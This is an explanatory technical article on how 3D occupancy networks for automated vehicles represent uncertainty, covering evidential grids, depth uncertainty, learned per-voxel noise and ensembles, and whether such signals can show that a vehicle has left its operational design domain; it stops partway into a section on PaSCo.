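# Uncertainty in 3D occupancy prediction and its use for detecting when an automated vehicle leaves its operational design domain

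## What are an occupancy map and an operational design domain?

An occupancy map is a three-dimensional grid that records which parts of the space around a vehicle are filled and which are empty. Automated vehicles can compute this map from camera images, LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or both. The neural network that computes it is called an occupancy network. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions (road types, weather, light and speeds) for which a manufacturer designs an automated driving system.

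The term "occupancy map" comes from computer vision, and "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from safety engineering. The two are connected because a vehicle needs to detect when it has left its ODD, and an occupancy network can estimate uncertainty for each part of the scene. A rise in that uncertainty could be used as a sign that the vehicle has left its ODD, but how well this works is an open question. Much of the confusion about it comes from mixing up concepts that have separate definitions.

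### The grid

Occupancy maps predate deep learning. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces them to occupancy grid mapping, a mobile robotics technique that uses noisy measurements to estimate the probability that an obstacle fills each cell of a map. Networks that also predict what fills each cell were first developed for indoor scenes. MonoScene, which uses a single camera, and the camera-only occupancy network that Tesla presented at a 2022 workshop then extended the approach to outdoor driving.

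*SurroundOcc* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a standard example. It provides occupancy labels for nuScenes, a large public dataset of recorded drives. Its grid extends 50 m from the vehicle to the front, the rear and each side, and from 5 m below the origin of the coordinate system to 3 m above it. The grid is divided into 0.5 m cubes, called voxels, giving 200 by 200 by 16, or 640,000. Each voxel has one of 17 labels: one for empty space, ten for objects (barrier, bicycle, bus, car, construction vehicle, motorcycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, trailer, truck) and six for the setting (drivable surface, other flat ground, sidewalk, terrain, man-made structures, vegetation). This resolution is coarse enough that a standing adult is only about four voxels high and the height of a kerb is lost within a single voxel.

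Wei and colleagues computed these voxel labels from LiDAR scans instead of having people label them by hand. They combined the scans from a whole drive, handling moving objects separately from the static scene, then fitted a surface through the points to close the holes. Each filled voxel took the class of the nearest labelled point, a step they found sensitive to errors in the original point labels. The "ground truth" is therefore an estimate, and some of the errors later attributed to a network will be errors in the labels.

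### One frame through SurroundOcc

SurroundOcc is also the name of the network that Wei and colleagues trained on these labels. It takes six 1600 by 900 pixel images, one from each camera around the vehicle. A standard image network, ResNet-101, turns each image into feature maps at several resolutions. A feature map is a grid of vectors that encode what is visible at each spot, such as an edge, a texture or part of a wheel. These maps are still two-dimensional, because a pixel shows the direction of an object but not its distance.

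The network moves from 2D images to 3D using voxel queries, one vector for each position in a 3D grid. It uses the cameras' known positions and optics to project each grid position into the images where it is visible. In each of these images, the network samples features at a few learned offsets around the projected point and adds them up with learned weights. It then averages the results across the images. The output is a 3D feature volume with one vector per position. Two positions on the same line of sight, such as at 10 m and 30 m, project to the same pixel and draw on much the same part of the image. The network has to tell them apart using regularities it learned in training, which causes much of its uncertainty.

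The network builds the volume at several resolutions, enlarging each coarse version and adding it to the next finer one. At the finest level it produces 17 scores for every voxel and converts them into probabilities that sum to one. A voxel near the bumper of a parked car might get 0.70 for car, 0.20 for empty, 0.06 for truck and small probabilities for the other classes. The finished map usually keeps only the most probable label for each of the 640,000 voxels, but most of the uncertainty estimates in this field are computed from the full set of nearly 11 million probabilities. The whole pass took 0.34 seconds on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

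### What planners gain, and how to score it

The older way to describe traffic to a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, is a list of boxes, one around each detected object. Boxes work well for cars but badly for a fallen tree, because the detector may have no class for it, and for an excavator, because a box large enough for the arm also encloses a lot of empty space. Wei and colleagues say they predict occupancy because real objects come in arbitrary shapes and in more classes than any list can hold. Xu and colleagues add that the common bird's-eye view, which flattens the scene onto a plane, loses the height information needed to tell whether a vehicle fits under an overhanging load. An occupancy network can mark space as filled without correctly naming what fills it, although in the 17-label format it must still pick one of the sixteen names.

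Boxes are still useful because each one follows a particular car and can include its heading and speed, whereas SurroundOcc maps a single instant. Wei and colleagues themselves consider the motion of occupied space more important for planning than the static map, so there is good reason to use both boxes and an occupancy map in planning.

The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. It compares the voxels that the network marks as filled with those that the labels mark as filled:

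IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of voxels filled in both the network's output and the labels, FP is the number filled only in the output, and FN is the number filled only in the labels. Suppose the labels contain 100 filled voxels and the network marks 90, 60 of them correctly. Then TP is 60, FP is 30, FN is 40, and the IoU is 60/130, or about 46%. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because most of the grid is empty, so a network that marked every voxel as empty would score highly. Mean IoU, or mIoU, computes the same ratio for each of the sixteen classes and averages them, so bicycles count as much as road surface.

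SurroundOcc reached an IoU of 31.5% and an mIoU of 20.3% on nuScenes in 2023. IoU by class was 37.3% for drivable surface, 30.9% for cars, 14.1% for pedestrians and 10.7% for construction vehicles. The labels describe thin surfaces, so a wall predicted one voxel too far away counts as both a missed wall and a false one. The low scores therefore do not mean that the network overlooked two thirds of all obstacles. Pedestrians still score far below drivable surface, and they are the class where a miss does the most harm.

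### The operational design domain

The usual definition of the ODD comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the six levels of driving automation. The ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system or one of its features, including limits of environment, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary for specifying these conditions. It arranges possible static and dynamic conditions in a hierarchy that a manufacturer can use to write an ODD definition. The standard does not cover monitoring of those conditions.

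Practitioners had wanted such a vocabulary. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people at suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish transport authority. All of them accepted the SAE definition but complained that an ODD had no standard format. Most also wanted a description of a wider zone beyond the ODD where the system performs worse but is still safe, which suggests that engineers do not expect a system to become unsafe as soon as it leaves its ODD.

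Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that the ISO hierarchy describes the surroundings of vehicles in general, which he calls the operational domain. The ODD is then the subset of that domain in which a specific system can operate safely. His example is a system that operates on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Each condition becomes a statement about an attribute (road type, presence of a pedestrian, speed), and each statement is true or false at a given time and place. The vehicle is inside its ODD while all three statements are true.

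Written this way, the definition does not mention a neural network, its training data or its error rate. A vehicle could check the statement about speed with a speedometer and the one about road type with a map, but only perception can establish that nobody is walking on the hard shoulder.

When a vehicle leaves its ODD or a component fails, the user or the automated system must perform the fallback. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in an EU-funded glossary, the user can either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, while the automated system can only bring it to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, and its form depends on the circumstances. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a car with a minor sensor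 fault on a highway pulls onto the hard shoulder and switches on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward LiDAR stops where it is.

Who performs the fallback depends on the level of automation:

- At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver supervises all the time. The driver is the fallback and never stopped being responsible.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD, and a person must be ready to take over on request. ISO/SAE (2021), the technically equivalent twin of J3016, gives the example of a traffic-jam feature for freeways that needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. Such a system may manage a safe stop by itself in some cases, but it cannot guarantee one.
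- At level 4 the system performs the fallback itself, and the design assumes no standby driver.

Whether a stop in a live traffic lane qualifies as a minimal risk condition is disputed. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, includes stopping in lane among the possible end states. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an argument for a stricter test, under which the vehicle should reach a place outside the travel lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle, not the automated system, makes that impossible. Otherwise, the argument goes, any system that can brake to a halt would count as level 4. In one of its examples, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but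 it still fails the stricter test. A fallback triggered by poor perception may likewise have to rely on that perception to leave the lane.

### Unfamiliar, misperceived, out of bounds

A moment of driving can be out-of-distribution (OOD), which means unlike the model's training data. It can be one that the network is likely to misperceive, so that the map will probably differ from the true state of the road somewhere that matters. Or it can lie outside the ODD, which people define in a written specification.

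A trailer carrying a wind-turbine blade along a permitted motorway at noon may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make it OOD. But it is a large, solid object in good light, so a network may well fill the right voxels and label them "trailer". An automated vehicle that encounters the trailer there is still inside its ODD.

Misperception without the other two is more ordinary. For example, a network may miss a pedestrian standing half behind a parked van on a permitted street, even though training sets contain many pedestrians and parked vans. The pedestrian score of 14.1% comes from nuScenes drives similar to those in the training set, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain it.

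A vehicle can also leave its ODD with nothing unusual in view. If a robotaxi may operate only within a mapped part of a city, the street one block past the boundary has similar lane markings and parked cars. A vehicle using the ISO/SAE traffic-jam feature leaves its ODD when traffic thins out, which if anything makes the scene easier to perceive. A system restricted to daylight leaves its ODD after dark, but its perception network may already be familiar with night scenes. The nuScenes dataset includes night drives, and Wei and colleagues show pictures in which SurroundOcc recovers fine detail at night and in rain. They give no separate scores for those conditions, so the pictures are weak evidence of accuracy, but night scenes are clearly not new to that network.

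The properties can also change independently. If a manufacturer withdraws permission for a district, the ODD changes but the network's outputs do not. If engineers add a thousand turbine blades to the training set, the blade stops being OOD without any change to the ODD. The three often coincide, however, as in a snowstorm that a system has neither permission nor training to handle. Manufacturers also have good reason to collect their training data mainly inside the ODD, which would bring the conditions the network is familiar with closer to those in which it is permitted to operate. This is the best argument for using unfamiliarity as a warning of ODD exit, but only tests can show how far it holds for a given system.

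### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, occlusion or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, however many vans the model has trained on, the images still do not show whether someone is standing behind the parked van. Another sensor in a better place could detect a person there, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The turbine blade should raise it, and training on enough examples of turbine blades should lower it.

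A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. A voxel with 0.5 for "empty" and 0.5 for "pedestrian" may lie behind a van, or it may belong to an object unlike any in the training data. In the second case, the network can just as easily output 0.99 for the wrong class. Epistemic uncertainty is the natural candidate for detecting OOD input, while either kind can indicate likely errors. Neither kind is inherently tied to the ODD, because the network did not learn where a permitted district ends.

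### AUROC and FPR95

To test whether a score separates abnormal moments from normal ones, researchers collect examples of both and compare their scores. Consider 20 normal and 20 abnormal frames, with these invented uncertainty scores:

| Uncertainty score | Normal frames | Abnormal frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

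AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random abnormal frame scores above a random normal one. The 20 abnormal and 20 normal frames form 400 pairs. The 16 abnormal frames at 0.9 score above all 20 normal frames, which gives 320 pairs. The three at 0.5 score above only the ten normal frames at 0.2, which adds 30, and the one at 0.1 scores above none. The AUROC is therefore 350/400, or 87.5%, where guessing would give 50% and a perfect ordering 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value is no evidence that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

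FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. Its value depends on which class counts as positive. If abnormal frames are the positives, the detector must flag 19 of the 20 abnormal frames, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. Ten of the 20 normal frames also score at least 0.5, so the FPR95 is 50%, a rate of false alarms. If normal frames are the positives, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 normal frames, so it accepts every frame scoring up to 0.6. Four abnormal frames are also accepted, so the FPR95 is 20%, a rate of missed abnormal frames. Papers use both conventions, so their FPR95 figures are comparable only if the positive class is the same.

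Neither measure depends on how often abnormal moments occur, and they are very rare on the road. A detector that checks three maps a second with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag more than a hundred normal maps an hour.

Both measures also depend on whether the testers count OOD frames, frames with large errors or frames from outside the ODD as abnormal. A score can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the normal frames come from a street inside a permitted area and the abnormal ones from an identical-looking street outside it, a score computed from the images alone should have an AUROC of about 50%, however good the network is.

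## How does an occupancy map record what the sensors leave unclear?

An uncertainty score can use only what the map records about each voxel. The earliest occupancy grids recorded one number per cell, the probability that the cell is filled. Later designs also record how much evidence that probability is based on, or how large the errors usually are in similar places.

### Adding up the readings

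A classical grid needs a rule that turns one sensor reading into a probability that a cell is occupied. This rule is called the inverse sensor model because it infers the state of the world from the reading. For a LiDAR beam, the model raises the probability for the cell where the beam hit something and lowers it for the cells the beam crossed, while the cells behind the hit keep their previous probabilities. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) uses a probability of 0.88 for a hit and 0.38 for a cell that the beam passed through.

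To combine readings over time, the grid stores the log-odds of each probability p:

L = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of L = 0. Each new reading adds its log-odds to the total, and p = 1 / (1 + e^−L) converts the total back to a probability. This form of Bayes' rule needs one addition per cell. Suppose a cell starts at 0.5 and two readings each give 0.7. Each reading adds log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the total is 1.69 and the probability is about 0.84.

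Adding the log-odds of the readings is correct only if their errors are independent. Ten readings of 0.7 raise the cell's occupancy probability to 0.9998, even if all ten come from the same reflection in a puddle. Mapping software usually caps the total log-odds, but a common cap of 10 still allows a probability of 0.99995.

If the second reading is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the two log-odds cancel and the cell returns to 0.5, the same value as a cell that no beam has ever reached. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024) describes the convention that 0.5 means "unknown". A planner that follows this convention will treat a cell that cyclists keep riding through like a cell behind a wall. Looking from another angle may show what is behind the wall, but more readings of the cyclists' cell may continue to disagree.

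### A separate mass for "unknown"

Evidential grids distinguish these cases. They use Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that allows belief to stay uncommitted. Each cell has masses for "occupied", "free" and "unknown" that sum to one. A cell that no beam has reached has all its mass on "unknown".

Berlenko and Krinkin convert ordinary probabilities into masses. A reading of 0.7 becomes 0.4 occupied and 0.6 unknown, and a reading of 0.3 becomes 0.4 free and 0.6 unknown. Dempster's rule then combines the two readings by multiplying their masses pair by pair. "Occupied" with "unknown" counts as occupied, "free" with "unknown" counts as free, and "unknown" with "unknown" stays unknown. "Occupied" with "free" is a contradiction, and its mass, called the conflict K, is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 here. The rule drops this mass and divides the rest by 1 − K so that the masses again sum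 to one.

| Readings of the cell | Probability in a classical grid | Occupied | Free | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of 0.7, one of 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Five of 0.7, five of 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Two of 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |

A classical grid cannot distinguish the top three rows, but the evidential grid can. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that under Dempster's rule, every informative reading lowers the unknown mass, whether or not the readings agree. The unknown mass therefore reflects how much the sensor has observed a cell, and a low value does not guarantee that the cell's state is clear. The conflict K is a better sign of disagreement, and earlier work on vehicle grids used it to find moving objects. Yager's rule, an alternative to Dempster's, adds the conflict to the unknown mass. In the second row, this would give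 an unknown mass of 0.52, partly undoing the separation between conflict and lack of observation.

It is less clear that evidential grids produce better maps. Berlenko and Krinkin point out that earlier comparisons chose the sensor settings for each method separately. In their simulation with several robots, the evidential grid's boundaries were 12% sharper than the log-odds grid's before they matched the settings and 22% less sharp afterwards. With matched settings, the log-odds grid also classified 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points more cells correctly. When they matched the settings in another reasonable way, the two grids were equally accurate in a single-robot simulation, and the evidential grid did slightly better on other measures. A path planner succeeded on 99.8% of its tasks with either map. The grids were two-dimensional and the real data came from indoor LiDAR, so these results may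 not apply to roads. Still, they suggest that the reason to use an evidential grid is the extra number it keeps rather than any improvement in the probability.

That number is also useful for training data. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) gives every voxel occupied, free and uncertain masses, computed from the sensor's false positive and false negative rates. SurroundOcc's labels come from closing the holes in a surface and don't mark which voxels the LiDAR measured.

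According to *Combined Registration and Fusion of Evidential Occupancy Grid Maps* (2023), separate masses make it possible to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. "Epistemic" here means missing knowledge about one cell, which another observation could supply, not gaps in what a network has learned. A cell behind a parked van can have a high unknown mass even on a street that is well represented in the training set. A high unknown mass therefore does not indicate out-of-distribution input, and it has no fixed relation to the ODD.

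### Evidence as a network output

A neural network can produce masses of this kind without counting beams. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, changed the last step of an ordinary classifier. That step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. They replaced it with a function that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e for each of K classes. From these amounts they compute:

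S = (e₁ + … + e_K) + K

belief in class k = e_k / S

uncertainty = K / S

The total S starts with one unit for each class, so with no evidence S equals the number of classes, K, and the uncertainty is 1. In the paper's ten-class example, 40 units of evidence for one class give S = 50, a belief of 0.8 in that class and an uncertainty of 0.2. With the 17 labels of SurroundOcc, the same 40 units would give S = 57 and an uncertainty of 0.30, so uncertainty values from networks with different label sets are not comparable.

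The formula separates the two meanings of 0.5 much as the grid does. For a voxel with only two classes, free and filled, one unit of evidence for each gives S = 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Forty-nine units for each give S = 100 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The probability of "filled" is 0.5 both times. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls the first kind of case "balanced and uncertain" and the second "balanced and certain".

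Researchers have used the method in mapping. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) uses the same formula in a learned inverse sensor model. *E2-BKI* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a mapping system for outdoor robots. The system groups labelled 3D points into ellipsoids, lets the more uncertain ellipsoids affect a smaller area of the map and discards the most uncertain ones.

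The term "evidence" overstates what the network provides, which is a learned output like any other, whereas evidence in a grid grows because a beam hit something. Sensoy and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls evidence for wrong classes towards zero, which teaches the network to output little evidence for training examples that it cannot classify. The penalty does not cover kinds of input that were missing from training, so only tests can show how the network handles them.

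Some of those tests went well. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary classifier predicted wrong digits with high confidence, while their classifier's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which extends the idea from classes to continuous quantities, reports higher uncertainty on outdoor driving images unlike the training data, with results on a par with competing methods. Later work is more critical. True epistemic uncertainty should vanish as training data grow without limit, but Shen and colleagues (2024), building on earlier criticism, argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that evidential uncertainty does not. They regard the method as closer to an OOD detector. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024)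 concludes that the values have no quantitative meaning and allow only comparisons between inputs.

Given this criticism, K/S could still be used to rank inputs by familiarity, but an uncertainty of 0.2 could not be treated as a measured amount of ignorance. An engineer would therefore have to set any alarm threshold by testing.

### Depth, the main doubt in a camera map

LiDAR measures distance, but camera-based occupancy networks such as VoxFormer and OccFormer rely on an estimate of each pixel's depth. A 5% error at 40 m is 2 m, or ten voxels of 0.2 m. *α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scaled the true depths by up to 20% to imitate such errors and found that the map became markedly less accurate.

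α-OCC has two parts: a conformal prediction method, which turns the finished probabilities into sets of labels, and Depth-UP, which carries the uncertainty about depth into the map. Depth-UP starts from an existing depth network and freezes it. Su and colleagues add a small output branch that predicts a standard deviation σ for each pixel, beside the depth estimate d̂ that the network already produces. They train only this branch, using the true depth d and the loss

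(d − d̂)² / (2σ²) + log σ

This loss penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution. If the estimate is wrong by 1 m, a predicted deviation σ of 0.2 m gives a loss of 10.9, one of 5 m gives 1.6, and one of 1 m gives 0.5. The loss for a single pixel is lowest when σ equals the size of its error. Since that error is not available when the branch predicts σ, the branch learns the typical error for pixels that look alike.

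Depth-UP then treats the depth of each pixel as a normal distribution along the pixel's line of sight, with mean d̂ and standard deviation σ. For every voxel on that line, it computes the probability that the depth lies between the points where the line enters and leaves the voxel. The original VoxFormer instead places one point at d̂ and marks the voxel containing it as filled.

When a line runs straight through a 0.2 m voxel centred on the mean, the voxel covers 0.1 m on either side of the mean. At a standard deviation of 0.2 m, it receives about 38% of the mass, and the next voxel in each direction receives 24%. At a standard deviation of 1 m, it receives about 8% and its neighbours receive almost as much, so a sharp surface is spread over many voxels along the line.

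Rays from several pixels usually pass through the same voxel. Depth-UP adds up the pixels' contributions and caps the sum at 1. Su and colleagues call the result the probability that the voxel is occupied, but it is an upper bound on that probability. Thirteen pixels, each with an 8% chance that its point falls in the voxel, are enough to reach the cap, yet if the points are independent, the chance that at least one falls in the voxel is only about 66%. Near the camera, where many pixels cover each voxel, a value of 1 may therefore overstate the probability that the voxel is occupied.

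The network uses this graded map in place of the old map of zeros and ones. To help with classification, a small image network, ResNet-18, extracts features from the depth estimates and their deviations, and the occupancy network combines these with the ordinary image features. The final output is still one set of class probabilities per voxel, with no separate score for depth uncertainty.

Su and colleagues compared each network with and without Depth-UP on SemanticKITTI and KITTI-360, two public driving datasets with 0.2 m voxels.

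| Network and dataset | IoU without | IoU with | mIoU without | mIoU with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxFormer, SemanticKITTI | 44.02% | 45.85% | 12.35% | 13.36% |
| OccFormer, SemanticKITTI | 37.48% | 41.64% | 12.83% | 14.56% |
| VoxFormer, KITTI-360 | 38.76% | 43.25% | 11.91% | 13.55% |

The gains are consistent but may be smaller than they appear. OccFormer's published mIoU on SemanticKITTI is 13.46%, higher than Su and colleagues obtained in their own run, so the improvement over the published figure is 1.1 points instead of 1.7. The added ResNet-18 also makes the model 19% larger. Some of the gain could come from this extra capacity, since their comparison doesn't include a version in which that network receives the depth estimates without the deviations. The graded map adds almost no parameters, so its effect is easier to separate from that of extra capacity. By itself, it raised VoxFormer's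 IoU on SemanticKITTI by 0.9 points and its mIoU by 0.2. The full method processed about 20% fewer frames per second.

Results were mixed for the classes that matter most for safety. VoxFormer's IoU for persons on KITTI-360 rose from 1.63% to 3.13%, but its IoU for bicyclists on SemanticKITTI fell from 3.32% to 1.18%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which merge LiDAR scans over time and leave ghost trails behind moving objects.

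The predicted deviation was highest very close to the camera, lowest at about 15 m, and rose again beyond that. A large deviation at 45 m is therefore routine on a familiar road inside the ODD, so a monitor that averaged the deviation over the image would react to an open view as well as to an unfamiliar one.

### Learned noise in each voxel

Depth is only one source of ambiguity. Two systems from 2026 try to learn aleatoric uncertainty for the voxels themselves, each at a different stage.

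*VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each voxel by the weighted share of its 26 neighbours that carry the same label. The six neighbours that share a face count 1 each, the twelve that share only an edge count 0.1 and the eight that share only a corner count 0.3, for a maximum of 9.6. A voxel deep inside a uniform block scores 1. A voxel halfway up a pole one voxel wide matches only the voxels above and below it, so it scores 2/9.6, or about 0.21. The paper treats a low score as a sign that occlusion and depth errors are likely to distort the camera data at that location.

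One method pairs low-scoring voxels with nearby high-scoring voxels of the same class and measures how the network's internal features differ between them. During training, it adds random differences of this kind to the features at two strengths and trains a separate output branch on each. At run time, it adds no differences and averages the outputs of the two branches.

The consistency score is computed from the true labels, which a vehicle on the road does not have. At run time, the network outputs only ordinary class probabilities, which the training should have made more robust. With VoxDet, a recent camera-based occupancy network, mIoU on the SemanticKITTI validation set rose from 18.73% to 19.19%. Expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged over confidence bins weighted by size, barely changed, from 0.1626 to 0.1621. With another network, CGFormer,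 ECE fell more clearly, from 0.2212 to 0.1972. Duan and colleagues call their method a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty.

FreeOcc does produce a score at run time. Zhang, Metari and colleagues (2026), in *FreeOcc*, use past LiDAR scans to forecast which voxels will be filled at six moments, from half a second to three seconds ahead. For each voxel and each moment, a fast decoder outputs a probability and a second number s, the logarithm of a variance. The training loss for s is

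e^−s × (prediction error) + 0.5 s

where the prediction error is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A large s discounts the error but costs something in itself. The loss is smallest when s equals the logarithm of twice the expected error. In places where the decoder typically gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, s should settle near −3.9. Where it can do no better than 0.5, s should settle near 0.3.

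FreeOcc uses s to weight the decoder's forecast by 1 / (1 + e^s), which is 98% in the easy case and 42% in the hard one. The remaining weight goes to a slower generative branch that builds its forecast in ten steps. On nuScenes, this blend reached an mIoU of 32.1% for filled versus empty space, ignoring classes, compared with 30.5% for a plain average of the two branches. The score s therefore carries some information about where the decoder errs, at least on data like the training set.

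Pictures of two nuScenes scenes show how s changes with the forecast horizon. At half a second, high values gather around moving objects and the edges of surfaces. By three seconds, they have spread to the far field and most of the remaining structures. Zhang and colleagues do not measure this growth, but it is consistent with the fall in mIoU from 43.6% to 24.9% over the same period. The growth also occurs in ordinary traffic, because the future is harder to predict further ahead even when the scene is just as familiar and the vehicle may still drive there.

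### Why the estimate can stay low on an unfamiliar input

The losses of Depth-UP and FreeOcc have the same basic form: each trains an output branch to predict the size of the error from the features of the input. The branch predicts a small error when the features resemble those of pixels or voxels that the network got right in training. The loss does not determine what the branch predicts for features unlike any in the training set.

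In unfamiliar conditions, the depth branch may output either a large or a small deviation. Fog hides texture, so if blank walls caused large depth errors in training, the branch may output a large deviation in fog too, and the alarm would be correct by luck. On a wet road at night, the deviation could be too small. Suppose the training data contain no such roads and the network mistakes a reflected headlight for a real lamp farther away. Because lamps are bright and sharp, the network may have learned that their depth is easy to estimate. It could then place the road surface 3 m too far away with a deviation of only 0.2 m. The road's true voxels would lie fifteen deviations from the mean and receive almost no probability.

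FreeOcc's published results do not show which outcome is more common. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on nuScenes and ran it on SemanticKITTI without retraining. Its mIoU over the first three forecast steps was 24.3%, compared with an average of about 37% on nuScenes, but they do not report whether s rose along with the errors. They also timed it on 40 frames of a rainy nuScenes drive. It averaged 37.3 ms per frame, about the same as in dry weather, and they infer that the decoder's confidence stayed high for most of the scene. Timing cannot show whether that confidence was justified. Rain also may not count as unfamiliar for this network, since nuScenes includes it, and whether rain lies outside the ODD depends on the manufacturer's specification.

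Detecting unfamiliar input requires a different kind of estimate, which compares the input with the training data or measures how much several plausible models disagree about it.

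## How can a network signal that its input is unfamiliar?

The cheapest signal comes from the probabilities that an occupancy network already outputs. One summary of them is the highest class probability in a voxel. Another is the entropy, often called softmax entropy after the function that produces the probabilities:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The sum runs over all classes k. The entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, which gives 1 bit for two classes and about 4.1 bits for SurroundOcc's 17. A voxel with probabilities of 0.9 for "filled" and 0.1 for "empty" has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

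Training raises entropy where similar inputs had different labels, as with voxels behind parked vans, but it has no comparable effect on inputs unlike any in the training set. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the entropy of the clothing pictures overlapped with both. The entropy of the same unfamiliar picture could also be low for one network and high for another trained on the same data.

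### Disagreement between networks

If networks trained on the same data disagree about an input, the data did not determine the answer, and a deep ensemble uses this disagreement as its signal. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights and order of training examples. The ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. Each network trains on the full dataset because random resampling, which leaves each one with only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.

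The averaged prediction can have high entropy for two reasons, and a standard formula separates them:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the members, or expected entropy, is the uncertainty that remains within each network, and it serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information measures the disagreement between networks and serves as the epistemic part. It is zero when all members output the same probabilities. Here are three invented voxels and two networks, with entropies in bits:

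| Voxel | "Filled", network A | "Filled", network B | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a parked van | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object, networks differ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unfamiliar object, networks agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the same for the van and for the object on which the networks disagree, so only the mutual information distinguishes them. Neither measure helps with the last voxel, because the two networks share training data and design and can make the same confident mistake.

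The choice between the two scores makes little difference on standard image benchmarks. Mukhoti and colleagues used a five-member ensemble to separate CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 97.7% with the entropy of the average and 97.2% with mutual information. They note that such benchmarks contain few ambiguous images. An occupancy grid has hidden and ambiguous voxels in every frame, so the choice should matter more there.

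An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and, if all members stay loaded, five times the memory. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra memory by using a single network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations in a network to zero during training. Engineers normally switch it off afterward, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the same input several times. They show that the varying outputs approximate Bayesian inference, which averages over all the networks that are plausible given the training data. Each extra sample still requires another pass through the network.

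Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argue that any sensible estimate of which networks remain plausible must depend on the data, but engineers often set the dropout rate without using it. They think it is more natural to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. Members that share most of their weights may well disagree less than independent ones, including on unfamiliar input.

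A network's predictions can also disagree between views from a moving camera. *UfM* (2026) measures this disagreement for a depth network across overlapping views of the same place, and can add it to any existing uncertainty estimate. However, an error that persists from view to view would produce no disagreement.

### Several networks inside one

*PaSCo* (Cao, Dai and de Charette, 2023) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by fitting its members into a single network, using a scheme called multi-input multi-output. It takes a LiDAR scan, fills in the parts of the scene that the scan missed, labels the voxels and separates individual objects.

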